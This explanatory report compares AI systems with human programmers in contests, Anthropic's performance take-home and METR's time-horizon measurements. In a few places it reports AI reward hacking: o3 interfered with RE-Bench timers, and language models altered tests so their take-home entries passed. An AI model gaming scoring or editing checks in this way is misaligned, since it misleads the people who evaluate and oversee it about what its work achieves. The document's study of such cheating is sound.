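In August, Ficek and colleagues ran their Nvidia system on the IOI problems during the contest, before they became public. For each problem, the system wrote 200 programs, submitted ten distinct ones, and used the scores to guide the next 200. After four such rounds, it wrote 1,000 more, tested them on inputs it had generated, and submitted the best ten. It scored 535.4 points. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports that the best of nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen from China, scored 498.27.

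Repeated rounds raised an earlier version of the system's average score on the 2025 IOI problems from 344 points after one round to 502 after five. Luck also affects the score. In five later runs on the 2026 problems, the standard version averaged 522 points, but its worst run scored 495, just below Xu's score.

By November 2026, ordinary commercial models could solve some problems of this difficulty on request. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), published on the Chinese portal 网易 (NetEase), describes a test with a five-day-old Codeforces problem. Only one of 519 contestants, Kevin114514, had solved it, almost 110 minutes into the contest. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5.

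That contest had seven problems, however, while the models had only one to solve. Kevin114514 spent about 39 minutes on the hard version after finishing an easier one, so two or three times is a more accurate estimate of the speed-up than nine. The testers checked the programs on their own computer, comparing them with a slow but reliable program on small cases, but didn't submit them to Codeforces. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, returned no solution. It replied with a command to test its guess, although its tools were switched off.

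### Whether the contests were fair

These contests gave people and AI systems the same number of hours but different resources. A finalist at AtCoder works alone, while an AI system can write hundreds of programs at once. OpenAI has not disclosed the computing cost of its ICPC and AtCoder entries, so nobody outside the company can compare its systems with people at equal cost.

ALE-Agent's win cost about $1,300, according to its developer, or $325 per hour of the contest. At the $150 an hour used earlier for an engineer, a person's four hours would cost $600. Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at the IOI. At an assumed rental price of $5 per chip-hour, ten hours at that peak would cost $38,000. Ficek and colleagues say that their comparison was not made with equal resources. An employer with one hard problem and a deadline might accept even a $38,000 bill, but such a system would be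 too expensive to use for every small task.

The number of attempts matters most in algorithmic contests, as the 2024 IOI result shows. The later systems kept to the same limits as human contestants. Submission limits matter less in heuristic contests, where contestants can score programs on their own machines. The 2026 heuristic final allowed a submission every five minutes, with no penalty for resubmitting, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*. The final accepted no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00. If OpenAI's system kept running through that break, it had up to ten more working hours than a finalist who slept.

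OpenAI sponsored both years' finals, which gave it a commercial interest in a contest it also entered. The sponsorship probably didn't affect the scores. AtCoder judged the final heuristic programs on inputs it hadn't used for the provisional ranking, and offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and won.

Selective reporting is a bigger concern. A company can enter only the contests that suit its models, or run a model privately and publish only a good result. Nvidia's IOI run was unofficial and unsupervised, so the public might not have heard about a failure. The AtCoder matches were public, and OpenAI lost one of them, which makes its later wins more convincing.

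### Contest problems and engineering work

Winning these contests shows that an AI system can find difficult algorithms and implement them as correct, fast programs, at least when the task is completely specified and a computer can check the answer. Some engineers do this for a living, including Nochide, who works in optimisation. Imajuku and colleagues compare AtCoder's heuristic problems to delivery routing, crew scheduling and factory planning. A company that has already defined how to score solutions to its scheduling problem could reasonably try an agent before hiring a specialist.

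The contests don't test most other parts of an engineer's job. A contest program can be unreadable and still win, since nobody has to maintain it.

OpenAI's tests suggest that contest results only loosely predict wider programming ability. The Codeforces rating of o1 was 415 points higher than that of o1-preview, which put o1 in the 89th percentile and o1-preview in the 62nd. But on 65 project-style tasks involving several files, o1 succeeded about 64% of the time, only 3 percentage points more than o1-preview. The skills do overlap, since o3 scored about 23 percentage points higher than o1 on a test based on real software bugs.

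Some contests are closer to a software engineer's job, such as ISUCON, a Japanese competition that gives contestants eight hours to speed up an existing web service. In 2026 the service was a photo-sharing network spread over five servers, with users in three regions. whywaita (2026) explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that the organisers placed no limits on AI use. In earlier years they had left out features that seemed too much for eight hours, but this time they included far more because they expected contestants with coding agents to cope.

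## The same problem with two hours and with unlimited time

Programming contests use a single time limit, but other tests have set the same problem with several limits, which shows how much people and AI systems each gain from extra time. In the best-known such test, from 2024, AI agents led human experts after two hours but trailed them after eight. In Anthropic's hiring test, people with unlimited time were still well ahead of Claude in January 2026. By July, a newer Claude model had written a program that needed 27% fewer clock cycles than Claude's best in January, which probably removed most of that lead.

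### Seven machine-learning tasks in 2024

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024. It has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as speeding up a training script or writing a fast kernel (a small program that does one heavy calculation on a graphics chip). For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helps most when time is short. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts.

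The humans' 32-hour result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that RE-Bench's time budgets stop at eight hours, and METR reached longer totals by taking the best of several attempts. A single expert working for 32 hours could have built on the first day's lessons, or could have stayed stuck on a poor idea that a second expert would have avoided. The crossover at a little under eight hours is a firmer result.

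METR later added the seven tasks to the set it uses to calculate time horizons. Scores on them became harder to interpret because newer models often cheated. When METR ran OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench in 2025, the model exploited the scoring in about 30% of runs, for example by interfering with the timer. On a similar, newer set of tasks, *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at pre-training, the first stage of training a language model. It scored 12.77 against the baseline's 14.17, where lower is better, and used about half as much computing power for training.

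### A program for an imaginary chip

About 1,000 people took Anthropic's hiring test in its first year and a half. The test was scored in clock cycles on a simulated chip, and the scores seem to have been a good way to identify strong engineers. One early applicant scored far above the rest and, soon after joining, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch.

In one clock cycle, the chip's basic time step, it can perform up to 12 ordinary arithmetic operations, six operations that each work on eight numbers at once, two reads from memory, two writes and one operation that controls what the program does next (sambhavg, 2026, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*). A simple program leaves most of this capacity unused, so much of the work is rearranging the calculation to use more of it.

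The calculation is short. *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* (2026) describes 256 "walkers" that move through a binary tree, a structure in which each point branches into two, for 16 rounds. In each round, a walker reads the number at its current point, combines it with its own number and scrambles the result. The scrambled result determines which branch the walker takes, so the program can't work out in advance which numbers it will need.

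The starting program in the released version takes 147,734 cycles, according to the documentation site Mintlify. Applicants taking the later two-hour version were given a faster one, which ran in 18,532 cycles.

Applicants originally had four hours. By May 2025, more than half of them would have scored higher by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the new starting point. He also cut the limit to two hours, because four-hour sessions were hard to schedule and delayed hiring by weeks. The shorter limit probably hurt applicants more than Claude, because people need a long time to understand the problem.

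Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score for the new version in under an hour. After two hours, it had matched the best applicant, who had used Claude 4 heavily.

### What extra time added

Anthropic published four scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on this version.

| Claude Opus 4.5 run | Cycles | Saved since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Casual session, about 2 hours | 1,790 | |
| Harness with more test-time compute, 2 hours | 1,579 | 211 (11.8%) |
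| Same harness, 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 92 (5.8%) |
| Improved harness, many hours | 1,363 | 124 (8.3%) |

The step from 2 to 11.5 hours is the only one that changes just the running time, and it brought the smallest gain. The time doubled about two and a half times, and each doubling saved about 36 cycles. At that rate, the older harness would have needed about 120 hours to reach 1,363 cycles. Two scores are too few to establish a rate, but the improved harness probably helped as much as several extra days of running time would have.

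A better model helped even more than extra time. Claude Opus 4 only got down to 2,164 cycles after many hours in the harness, while Opus 4.5 got down to 1,579 in two hours. Extra time could make up for a small difference between models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 got down to 1,548 in much more than two hours.

People gained more from the extra time than Opus 4.5 did. The best human score improved by more than 427 cycles, from about 1,790 in the two-hour test to well below 1,363 with unlimited time, though the two scores may come from different people. Opus 4.5 improved by 216 cycles between its two-hour harness run and its best result, even with an improved harness. Some of the strongest unlimited-time entries included complete small compilers, which arrange the chip's instructions automatically. Building one takes up much of a two-hour test, but someone with a week can use it to try many more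 arrangements.

The crossover time for Opus 4.5 was therefore more than two hours. A more exact estimate would require knowing how long the record-holder worked.

### An apparent limit on memory

In the casual session, Claude stopped partway through because it had concluded that the chip's memory was too slow to allow further improvement. Hume says most people reach the same conclusion.

Tejo's *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* gives the arithmetic behind such a limit. Each of the 256 walkers needs a number from the tree in each of the 16 rounds, for a total of 4,096 reads. The chip can do two reads per cycle, so the program seems to need at least 2,048 cycles.

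That calculation assumes a separate read for every walker in every round. But all the walkers start at the top of the tree, so a single read is enough for the first round. In the second round they can be at only two points, in the third at four and in the fourth at eight. The first four rounds therefore need 15 reads instead of 1,024, which lowers the limit by about 500 cycles. The program needs some extra work to give each walker the right number, but that work can go in slots that would otherwise be empty.

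Other AI runs also ended just above 2,048 cycles. Opus 4's best score was 2,164. dmytro's *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* used Gemini 3 Pro to write and select among many versions of the program, and reached 2,160 in about 30 minutes for $3. Two more hours brought almost no improvement. The models may have made the same assumption, which would explain why they stopped improving there, but these scores don't prove it.

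When Hume told Claude what cycle count was possible, it thought for a while and found a way past the limit. Claude had been capable of finding the trick but had no evidence that one existed. An engineer can get the same information from a colleague's better result or a public leaderboard. The score of 1,790 appears to come from that session, and if so, it slightly overstates what Claude can do without a hint. Hume mentions no hint for the harness runs, which did better.

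Claude needed only one number from a person to start making progress again. This suggests that an engineer who knows what is achievable can add a lot to work like this in a few minutes.

### Scores since the test became public

Anthropic's open challenge began in January 2026, with 1,487 cycles as the score to beat. One early entrant planned to spend an hour on it but became obsessed, and after four days had reached 1,524 cycles. Tejo got into the 1,500s by guiding Claude Code. In February, sambhavg reached 1,218 cycles, 145 fewer than Opus 4.5's best score.

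Others left nearly all the work to an agent. In *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, Yi wrote about five short sentences to Codex in total, and it got to 1,347 cycles. Codex kept ending its turn early despite an instruction to continue until it was below 1,000, so Yi occasionally checked on it and typed "keep going".

The investment firm Paradigm now hosts a leaderboard for the test. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists several AI scores from July 2026 or earlier.

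| Model | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 |
| GLM 5.2, repeated rounds | 48 hours | 1,404 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

In three hours, Opus 4.8 almost matched the score that Opus 4.5 reached in many hours with an improved harness. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, saved 586 cycles when it had 48 hours instead of three, though it also worked in repeated rounds rather than from a single prompt. Fable 5 beat that 48-hour result by 405 cycles in a twelfth of the time.

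Anthropic has not disclosed the human record, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten it. Mintlify says only that the record is "substantially better" than 1,363. The record is unlikely to be far below 999, because solutions of about 1,000 cycles use almost all of the chip's capacity. corsix explains in *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* that at this level, nearly every cycle has to contain the ideal mix of arithmetic, memory reads and control operations. Changing which instructions the program uses also changes how well they fit together, so even small improvements require searching a vast number of arrangements. The large lead that humans had in January is therefore probably small or gone by now.

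Paradigm describes its AI results, including Fable 5's score, as single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. Fable 5 may also have trained on some of the solutions and explanations that people had been publishing since January, which Opus 4.5 could not have done.

Cheating affected the public results too. Every first-day entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because language models had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Paradigm's leaderboard now runs each program on nine new sets of random inputs and counts the worst result.

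### Puzzles with very few instructions

Once Claude had matched the best applicants, Hume needed another test. He first tried a harder version of ordinary performance work, based on a problem he had solved at Anthropic, which was to turn the rows of a table into columns without causing delays in the chip's memory. Opus 4.5 avoided the problem by reorganising the whole computation, which Hume hadn't thought of. He ruled out that approach, but Claude still solved the problem when it had more time to think. Hume thinks Claude could draw on the experience of the many engineers who had struggled with similar problems.

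He then turned to puzzles inspired by the programming games of the studio Zachtronics. In one of those games, *Shenzhen I/O*, each chip holds about ten instructions and can store only one or two numbers. With so little storage, a program may have to keep track of information by which part of its code is running. For example, it could run one loop while a light is on and another while it is off, instead of storing the light's state as a number. Hume's puzzles reward the solution with the fewest instructions.

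Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle. Hume wrote more, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still outperform the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* attributes Claude's failures to how rarely such puzzles appear in its training data. That explanation fits Claude's success on the more familiar table problem, but the new test differs in other ways too. For instance, it provides no debugging tools, so part of the task is deciding whether to build some.

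People could therefore have an advantage on unfamiliar problems even when time is short, which the comparison with chess doesn't predict. But the evidence is limited to a few puzzles and a model from late 2025.

### Whether agents use the time they have

A longer time limit helps only if the agent keeps working. *AgentTime* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes on a set of programming tasks, almost regardless of their difficulty. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and spent longer on harder tasks.

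Even agents that keep going gain less and less. *EdgeBench* (2026), by the research group ByteDance Seed, followed five models for 12 hours on 134 tasks. The average score of each model closely followed the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here, t is the time in hours, S_max is the score the model approaches but never passes, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of that score, and β sets how quickly the curve rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, S_max was 55 points out of 100, t_mid was 0.8 hours and β was 0.93. These values give about 39 points after two hours and 51 after 12, and unlimited time would add only another four.

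A curve of this shape means people have the advantage at long time limits, but a newer model can raise the maximum, as Fable 5 seems to have done on the hiring test.

Newer agents may also keep improving for longer. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and repeated the tasks with limits as short as 1/128 of the full time. All six models in this part of the study scored higher with more time. On five of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points higher with the full time than with half of it. By the formula above, Opus 4.8 gained about three points between 6 and 12 hours, though on different tasks.

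The models' ranking also changed with the time limit. GPT-6 Astra did better when time was short, but Claude Fable 5.2 led at the full limit, 54.6% to 44.2%. Someone who tested only with a short limit would have chosen the wrong model for a long job. The Claude models tended to stop after using about the same share of the time allowed, so they worked longer under a longer limit even though the shorter one hadn't cut them off.

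Some of the improvement that agents measure while working doesn't carry over to new cases. In OWE-Bench, scores averaged 18 points lower on hidden cases than on those the agents could test against. When an agent spends many hours improving its score on the visible cases, the gain can therefore overstate how much better its program has become.

An employer can also divide the time among several shorter runs and keep the best result. *Infrathon* (2026) compared this approach with a single long run on six tasks in speeding up AI software, using the same total computing time for both. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with several short runs on three. On one task, each model's long run was behind the better of two 12-hour runs after 12 hours. Claude's long run overtook it after 12.67 hours and Astra's after 13.90, when each had used little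 more than half the computing time of the two shorter runs combined.

At least for Astra, several short runs worked less well than one long run. If the same is true of people, RE-Bench's method of combining eight-hour attempts understated what an expert could have done in 32 hours.

### Twelve hours against established expert solutions

By late 2026, agents were improving on solutions that experts had developed without a short deadline. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) presents 100 open-ended research problems from 23 scientific fields. An agent receives a working program and has up to 12 hours to improve it. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81. On average, both passed the expert solutions within the first two hours.

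EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 beat the expert solutions on 67 problems and Grok 4.7 did so on 61. Opus 5.5 won by more than five points in 72 of its 86 wins. Each model had only one run per problem, and hidden tests decided the final scores.

The 12-hour limit applied only to the agents. The expert solutions are established methods from each field, which may have taken anything from days to years to develop, so the result doesn't give a crossover time.

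The agents could also adapt a method to one particular problem and scoring rule, an advantage the original experts may have lacked, since an established method usually has to work on many problems. Xuan reports that the agents' best solutions mostly adapted or combined existing methods. This is useful work, and much of what performance engineers do is similar, but it is easier than inventing those methods.

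FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether agents can improve on experts' own code. Its creators took the software behind 48 computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that performed better than the original. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

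Here too, the authors had no five-hour limit, so Opus 5.5 probably had less time than they did, yet it beat them on more than half of the tasks. But the agents started with a finished system that had a gap where the addition belonged, while the authors had to work out that something was worth adding there. An author with another five hours and the same scoring rule might also improve on the published code.

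## Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. For the best public models, it rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. Unlike a programming contest or a hiring test, it puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of several days on one scale. But the people whose times set the scale are new to the code they work on, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace 27 hours of an experienced engineer's work on a familiar project.

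### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them for the original measurements. Sixty-six are short tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, and take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The other seven are the eight-hour machine-learning tasks of RE-Bench.

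Next, METR times its baseliners and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5, so a single very slow attempt has less influence. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR typically has about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks in its 2026 set, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead.

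The model then attempts the same tasks in a harness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and tokens. Some tasks are scored only as pass or fail, and METR sets a pass mark for the others. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before the results count.

METR fits a curve to these passes and fails, using the formula

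log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here, t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success and log is the natural logarithm. The left side, the logarithm of the odds of success, is zero when p is 50%. A more capable model has a higher α. Each doubling of t lowers the left side by β, so a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. METR chooses the α and β that best match the model's results, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

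The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The left side is zero there, so t₅₀ = 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is about 1.386, so t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β).

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve, so the formula can predict GPT-5's success rate at any other task length. From 25 to 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings, so β = 1.386 / 2.45 ≈ 0.565. With t in minutes, α = 0.565 × log₂ 137 ≈ 4.01.

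| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

### What a horizon means

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, though it is often misread as the length of time a model can work on its own. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. GPT-5 might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. An agent can also run for days on a task that it never completes.

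METR also doesn't count several short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and the rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

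This variation between tasks makes the curve hard to interpret. If every hour of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a model that completed half of the 137-minute tasks would complete a quarter of tasks twice as long and about 9% of eight-hour tasks. GPT-5's curve instead gives 36% and 26%, respectively. Perhaps agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, or perhaps some long tasks are easy for them from start to finish. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalysed METR's run-level data, concludes that horizon curves can't separate these explanations. Repeated runs of the same task can separate them, but only under certain assumptions, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

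A horizon is also different from a crossover time. In the original study, the baseliners succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST tasks, so a model that completes half the tasks of some length may be doing as well as the baseliners, or better. To find a crossover time, METR would have to compare the model's results with the baseliners' at each time limit.

### From 50 minutes to 12 hours

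| METR's measurement | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026, corrected in March | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026, new tasks | Public models | Up to 27 hours |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

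Growth then sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the figures METR released in January 2026, puts it at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for solving tasks) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

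A forecast by Ajeya Cotra of METR shows how hard it was to keep up with AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought growth might have accelerated, so her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

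Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of 2026 on the sort of software tasks METR used, though it might no longer be measurable by then.

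Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks and Opus 4.6 could already do most of them. METR can't locate the point where success falls to 50% without tasks that the model usually fails. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

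In February, METR had published a higher figure for Opus 4.6. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. In a note on modelling assumptions later that month, METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the earlier figure for Opus 4.6 was at most about 15 hours. Older models' horizons changed less. This is probably because a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the effect is largest for models that solve nearly every task.

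By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to look quickly for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR (2026) concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit. It judged the model's progress to be roughly on trend, based partly on information Anthropic had shared.

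### Tasks that take several weeks

Cotra also doubts that the idea of a time horizon will still make sense for tasks lasting several weeks. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, since each step depends on the result of the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, since one person can build an online shop's checkout page while another builds its inventory system. A written plan may help even if one person does it all. Projects lasting years almost always consist of smaller pieces.

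If large projects could be divided perfectly into smaller tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on a project of any size. Some copies of the agent would plan and assign the tasks, and others would complete them. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a big project rely on a shared understanding of it that the written tasks don't capture. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and will do tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, and she thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software.

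One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time that a large team needs instead of the time one person needs. On that scale, a project that 20 people could finish in a week would count as a one-week task. This would suit the way companies build large programs, but it would be expensive because METR would have to pay a whole team for each attempt.

### The November 2026 update

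METR published its next set of horizons on 20 November, after adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, so the slowdown predicted in the forum post had not appeared.

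At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, a 50-minute horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about six hours by November 2026. At the new rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to 167 hours, or a month of work, in nine and a half months. Models would then complete half of month-long tasks of this kind by about September 2027, more than a year before the earliest date that Kwa and colleagues gave. Naam disputes such extrapolations because OpenAI's and Google's own figures for research work inside the companies are far lower.

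The 27-hour figure is close to the median forecast that Cotra abandoned, and well below the 100 hours she expected instead. METR had changed the tasks, so the figure isn't a fair test of either forecast. If Opus 4.6's 12 hours had carried over to the new set, nine months of growth at the new rate would have brought the best model to about 68 hours. The same growth from 5.3 hours, the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, would have brought it to about 30. Either the 12 hours was too high, or an hour of human work on the new tasks is harder for models than an hour on the old ones. The first and last rows of the table above therefore show the growth between them only roughly.

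Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with skilled people METR had tested. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat them. Employers can use this comparison more easily than a time horizon because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve or a 50% success rate. It doesn't show whether the models would also match or beat the best specialist in a particular kind of optimisation.

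One of METR's recent optimisation tests is a constrained version of the NanoGPT training competition. METR (2026) rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on this test and information from Anthropic.

People were still better at tasks that require judgement, such as designing tests for AI systems. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. In September, METR had tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a similar task, using a dataset of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving at work that is hard to score. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

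Part of the gap probably comes from training, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to appear, as when choosing a research direction. Software engineers make many such choices, such as which feature to build or how to divide a system into parts. METR also saw this weakness in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult software tasks.

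### The people behind the human times

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. They are good engineers, but unlike AtCoder finalists, they aren't selected for being among the best in the world.

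They also come to each task with little or no background. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with changes that METR needed in its own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A maintainer may remember a similar bug, know where to look, and know whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair, while a contractor has to work these things out.

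If the same ratio held for the newest tasks, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. This is only an illustration, because the ratio comes from a small set of changes to one organisation's code. It might be smaller on longer tasks, where a newcomer has more time to learn the code, or larger on a program with decades of history. Even so, using maintainers instead of newcomers as the comparison could change the horizon by a factor of 5 to 18, which is equivalent to about eight to 15 months of AI progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

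METR accepts this limitation. It compares its baseliners to new hires or freelance contractors, and says that their times probably overestimate how long an expert would need in their ordinary job. The agents also start without background, so the comparison is fair in that respect. When Kwa and colleagues measured task length by the contractors' times, the agents' results on METR's own code were compatible with their horizons. The horizons therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to what an agent can do compared with a capable person who is new to the code.

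The tasks are cleaner than most engineering work. Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as unrealistic and METR's sample of baseliners as small and biased. A larger sample would make the estimates of human completion times more precise, but the difference between contractors and maintainers would remain.

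### Whether the statistics hold up

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a curve whose slope could vary with task length, and fitted it to the data. The curve was close to METR's straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A task that takes a person half an hour was barely harder for the models than one that takes a few minutes.

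As a result, going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian think that a rise from four minutes to 15 may be quite a small improvement. This mostly affects how to interpret growth before 2025. The leading models have since passed the flat region, so that region can't explain the recent growth from one hour to many.

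METR had tried flexible curves itself and found that they predicted no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that this was because METR fitted a separate curve to each model, while theirs is shared by all models. Their version was better at predicting results held back from the fitting. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The fitting doesn't use release dates, so the growth isn't an artifact of the formula.

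A shortage of long tasks is harder to fix by changing the formula. *how to game the metr plot* notes that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could improve its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. One commenter replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the six-year trend and on similar trends in other datasets, though this does less to defend any one model's score.

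In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times. For the rest, METR used expert estimates of how long a person would take.

The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% ones. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit a model's results on easy and hard tasks separately. If a new model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't got worse at anything. In a January list of limitations, METR (2026) acknowledged this and said a more flexible curve would be better. It had treated the 80% figure as an afterthought and wanted a method that people could easily understand.

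*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty. If half the tasks of that length are easier, with a 97% chance of success, and half are harder, with a 35% chance, the model completes only 66% of them. The easier tasks can't make up for the harder ones because no success rate can exceed 100%. When the chance on a typical task is 50%, the gains on easier tasks and the losses on harder ones cancel out.

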